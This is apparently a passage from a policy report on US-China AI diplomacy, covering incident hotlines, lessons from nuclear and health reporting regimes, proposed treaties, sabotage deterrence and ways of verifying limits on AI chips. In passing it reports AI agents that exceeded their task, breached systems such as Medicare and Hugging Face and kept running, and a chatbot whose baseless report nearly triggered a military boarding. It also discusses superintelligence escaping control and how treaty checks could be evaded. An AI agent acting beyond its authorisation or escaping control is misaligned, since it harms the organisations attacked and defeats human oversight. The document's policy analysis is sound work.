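Nobody in this sequence lies or acts unreasonably. Suppose the Chinese analysts began by thinking an attack and an accident equally likely. If Washington would deny an attack in either case, its denial should leave their estimate at 50%. A list of the agents' servers and stolen passwords would be better evidence, because China could use it to remove the intruders. If an innocent government would send such a list 80% of the time and an attacker only 10% of the time, receiving it should lower the estimated chance of an attack to about 11%. A warning channel therefore needs to carry technical details that the other side can check against its own records.

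Governments can also mislead themselves. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used an AI chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the account is right, the senior analyst's review was enough to prevent the boarding, and a hotline would have helped only if somebody had thought to call before sending the aircraft.

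### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Huxiu suggests that CNN's story about the ship, published on 18 September, prompted the later agreement on an incident channel. The timing fits, but Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold talks four months before the story.

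China's commerce ministry said the first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly the same.

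| Subject | The American account | The Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits | An "AI" dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A two-way communication channel | A two-way communication channel |
| Military AI, discussed in Shenzhen on 19 November | Humans take part in any military decision, and AI takes no major military action on its own | AI stays under human control, with no mention of military limits |

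The evidence for the last row is much weaker than for the others. The American version comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua for China's version, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

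The incident channel lacks most of what it would need to work. Neither government has published a definition of an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements leave out what happens after an alert. According to Huxiu, the two sides also disagree about who decides whether something seriously threatens national security, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

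The choice of negotiators may cause trouble too. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the talks, and both are responsible for economic policy. They can reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs the cyber forces that the other side would be worried about. Military officials, who talk separately, held two days of meetings on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and a memorandum on preventing accidents remains unfinished, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An alert about runaway agents would have to reach both groups before either reacted.

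It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations", but he named none (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). If that conversation counts as the exchange, the governments met the deadline. Taiwan's United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of a separate dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but neither government appears to have announced that it took place. There is also no public sign that the channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

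### What older warning systems teach

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year, the two governments set up a hotline. It used teleprinters because written messages reduce the risk of mishearing and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

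During the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. In the invented case above, Beijing could have used a similar message to explain why it was suddenly on alert.

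The hotline obliged nobody to report anything. Later agreements did.

| Agreement | What states must report | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear incidents that could start a war | Immediately | The other government |
| Convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | Radioactive releases that may cross a border and affect safety there | "Forthwith" | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
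| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Events that may become an international health emergency | Within 24 hours of assessing them | The World Health Organization (WHO) |

The 1971 agreement is closest to what the United States and China need. It covers unexplained events, so a government can send a warning before it knows what went wrong. It also requires the state whose weapon is involved to make every effort to render it harmless. An AI version could require a government to help stop agents that came from its own laboratories, wherever they are running.

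The 1986 convention was a response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted the convention five months after the accident. They could move that fast because negotiators started from voluntary guidelines on the subject that the IAEA had published the year before.

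Compliance is harder to judge, because few accidents have been serious enough to test the convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that an accident there caused it. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the scientists are right. High reporting thresholds let states keep quiet about small accidents that others could learn from.

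Governments could hide an AI incident more easily than a nuclear accident, because runaway agents leave no radioactive cloud that can be traced to its source. The International Health Regulations partly address concealment of disease outbreaks. They let the WHO act on reports from other sources and require a government to give a first reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks about them. This rule did not work well at the start of COVID-19, when the WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received an answer on 3 January. Still, the request created a record of what China had been asked and when.

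Governments can also suffer for reporting honestly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced travel restrictions on southern Africa. A country that reported runaway agents might find foreign customers cancelling contracts with its AI companies. Governments could discourage this by agreeing not to impose sanctions solely because a country promptly reported an incident.

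The health regulations avoid a long argument about definitions by asking four questions. Is the event serious? Is it unusual? Could it spread across borders? Could it lead to limits on travel or trade? A state must report if the answer to any two is yes. Four questions for AI might be:

- Did an AI system act outside what its operator had authorised?
- Did it reach computers in another country?
- Could it still be running, or start again?
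- Could another state mistake it for an attack?

For the Medicare breach, the answer to at least the first two questions is yes. If OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it documented the breach on 12 August, and the US government had then had 24 hours to pass on the warning, Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks before OpenAI's email. The July attack on Hugging Face would also count, even though both companies had their main operations in the United States, because the agents exceeded their task and others later used what they left behind. The US government would probably resent having to tell China about that attack.

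A low threshold for warnings produces many notices. OpenAI's review led it to inform more than 100 organisations, far too many for a direct line between heads of government to handle. Each government would need a technical desk for routine notices and a rule for when to alert its leaders. Both desks would also have to answer, and a government may refuse to. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a line for such calls existed.

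### Consultation among NATO allies

NATO's Article 4 is useful when the facts are unclear, because an ally that asks for consultations does not have to prove an attack or name an attacker. After Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, the allies consulted on 10 September and announced extra air defences on 12 September.

Allies could use the same procedure to compare server logs after an intrusion by AI agents. If several found the same agents, they would know within hours that the problem was bigger than one ministry's faulty software. This would be awkward if the intrusion began in an American laboratory, because the ally raising it would be asking the United States to explain itself in front of 30 other governments. A smaller government might prefer a private call.

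The meeting could also alarm countries that aren't attending. If NATO met about an attack on a power grid before anyone had identified the source, Russia and China might expect the alliance to blame them. The allies could easily send both a short message saying that they had not yet attributed the attack.

### Building national capacity first

Warning systems help governments react to an incident. The wider dispute is about how to prevent incidents and races for dominance. The least demanding approach is the American one, in which each country learns to test AI systems and shares what works.

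This needs no treaty and can start immediately. In the invented case, if the United States had had a competent institute with access to the laboratory's logs, it might have answered Beijing on Wednesday instead of the following Monday. According to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also wants countries to be able to audit models themselves so that they don't depend on "a handful of private actors", but he wants stronger international cooperation in sensitive areas too.

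Critics object that each country would be testing its own models. An American institute's finding that an American model is safe would not reassure Beijing, and a government racing to develop AI has a reason to accept weak results. Supporters can reply that countries that have shared tests for a few years will find it much easier to agree on standards later, which is probably true of tests for reliability. Governments will share less about dangerous abilities, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid also helps to train a model to do it.

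### Common standards with outside checks

Guterres wants governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight", Xinhua reported from the Council's November debate. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published by the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the US–China talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

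If China and the United States required the same tests, each would know what a passing result in the other country meant. Developers would also have less of an excuse to rush, since their rivals would face the same checks.

Inspectors who can examine a model closely can also learn how to copy it. Huxiu reports that in September three US government bodies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. Inspectors could reduce the risk by running agreed tests inside the developer's building and taking away only the scores. They would then have to verify that the developer had shown them its strongest model, which shared standards alone would not do.

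### Agreeing to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei goes beyond testing. He wants to slow the most advanced work, for example through a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models.

A slowdown leaves more time for lengthy preparations, such as training people to test models. It also requires an early agreement between the United States and China, because Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone waited 90 days with each generation of models, they would lose a six-month lead after two generations. With 60-day waits, they would lose a twelve-month lead after six. These figures assume that Chinese companies keep their present pace and gain nothing from American models.

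Bessent takes nearly the opposite view. He told CNBC that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that believes this will see any slowdown as a loss of protection. The best reply is that a lead protects a country from a rival's models but does little to protect it from its own. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked an American company while American models were ahead.

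Waiting for clear proof of danger before negotiating is risky because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an intelligence explosion would leave countries less time to coordinate a slowdown. Governments could negotiate the terms now and have the waits start only when AI does an agreed share of AI research, provided they can find a way to measure that share in both countries.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

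The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades, doesn't think a slowdown is enough. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement to stop countries from creating superintelligence, meaning AI with far greater general abilities than humans, until somebody knows how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition of participating countries.

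The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and states would ban research that makes AI training much more efficient.

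The case for the treaty depends on how likely one thinks a superintelligent system is to escape control. Giving up some years of progress is a modest sacrifice to someone who puts the chance at 30%, but to someone who puts it at 0.1%, it means delaying medicines and other benefits for very little reduction in risk.

The research ban seems the weakest part, even if one accepts the danger. Better algorithms are harder to inspect for than chips because they are ideas, which can be sent by email. Governments would have to monitor what researchers work on and publish, which would be intrusive in a democracy and easy to abuse anywhere. MIRI argues that the ban is unavoidable because better algorithms would otherwise let ever smaller groups of chips do what the treaty forbids. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of three a year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁴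 operations would allow models that now need 2.7 × 10²⁵, more than GPT-4 took.

MIRI accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told AFP that even an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The draft might still be useful after a disaster, as the IAEA's guidelines were after Chernobyl.

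### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) propose a strategy that does not need a treaty. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through AI. It would start by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, and would attack data centres if necessary. Each side knows this, so neither should try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

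This strategy appeals to states because they can follow it without trusting each other. It also accounts for the threat of pre-emptive strikes that worries Chan and colleagues. That threat will exist whether or not any state writes it into doctrine, which treaties tend to ignore. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make the threat more predictable, for example by building data centres away from cities and stating in advance which projects would provoke a response.

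Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, but to stop an AI project a state would have to strike first, before the project had harmed anyone, based on its own guess about how far the project had progressed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has focused on how that guess could be wrong. A government might miss the decisive advance because it came from a clever algorithm in an ordinary building, or attack a harmless project because it looked large.

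Defenders of deterrence can answer that it never required perfect information. Doubt about a rival's limits may make a government more careful. That works if the sides move slowly enough to notice each other's warnings, but an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for that.

Covert sabotage also revives the risk of misreading described at the start of this section, because it works best when it looks like an accident. Once laboratories expect sabotage, engineers may need weeks to find out whether a failed training run was caused by a bug or a Chinese operation. A policy meant to prevent one kind of crisis would therefore produce more ambiguous incidents for governments to discuss over the hotline.

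Hastings-Woodhouse treats the threat as one governments should plan for. She takes no position on whether the US government should take over AGI development, but if it did, she would want the project to have a division that tracks foreign progress and prepares for threats of military action. She would also want its leaders to stay willing to give up the race if they could not win it safely. Wang sounds less confident than he once did about how the race will end. VOA quotes a 22 November essay in which he finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

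### What inspectors could check

Standards, slowdowns and treaties all depend on finding out whether the other side complies. Deterrence does too, because a state can't punish a violation it hasn't detected.

| What to check | How | How far anyone has shown it | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Outside researchers already do this from public images | Spread the chips over small sites |
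| Number and place of chips | Sales records, inspections, location software | Partly: chip makers have records, and Nvidia has built location software that customers can choose to use | Smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| What the chips are doing | Tamper-proof features in the chip, or monitors on the cables | Mostly research and prototypes | Break the protection, since the cheater owns the machine |
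| A particular training run | Re-run random parts of it and compare | On small models | Leave the run out of the records |
| Secret projects | Intelligence and protected whistleblowers | Long used in arms control, not in an AI agreement | Keep the team small and loyal |

Satellites are good at finding the biggest sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and cooling equipment that is hard to hide. But a much smaller site could break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. One H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so sixteen of them, the most that MIRI would leave unregistered, would need almost five years to reach the limit. A thousand would reach it in 29 days and need only about 1.4 megawatts, the average demand of some 1,200 American homes. No satellite would pick that out, so a treaty with a low limit has to track the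 chips themselves.

Nobody has a full count of advanced chips today. Before the United States tightened its rules in November, the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by the end of 2027 from data centres it rents abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Inspectors who looked only at registered chips inside China would miss both. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so an agreement could record new ones at the factory. Those records would not cover older chips, but older chips matter less each year as they wear out.

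Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check a random sample. If a site with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the thousand. They would need a way to see what each chip had been doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. He and two colleagues later tested a related method on small language models. Nobody has publicly shown such checks working on a frontier training run when the two governments involved distrust each other.

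The hardware isn't ready either. In October 2025, researchers at American universities used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected part of server processors. With those keys, they could make Nvidia's protected mode appear to be on when it was off. The manufacturers had not designed these features to resist an owner with physical access, but under an AI treaty, inspectors would be checking the owner.

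A 2025 RAND study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that, after much more research, states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six mostly independent methods, from chip features to whistleblowers. If three independent methods each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one caught it. But the methods may share weaknesses. For example, a government with enough control over a site to tamper with its chips can probably also intimidate potential whistleblowers there.

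All of this concerns training, but some dangers arise afterwards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained, so an inspector who approved the training run would not have learned about the message board. Checking how laboratories use their models internally would require access to logs that companies guard closely, and no government has offered a rival comparable access.

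Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any government-run AGI project also develop technology for verifying any future agreements, and work with other countries on standards for it. Chinese and American engineers could start by trying to break each other's prototypes, using old chips and models that are already public. This would not commit either government to a slowdown.
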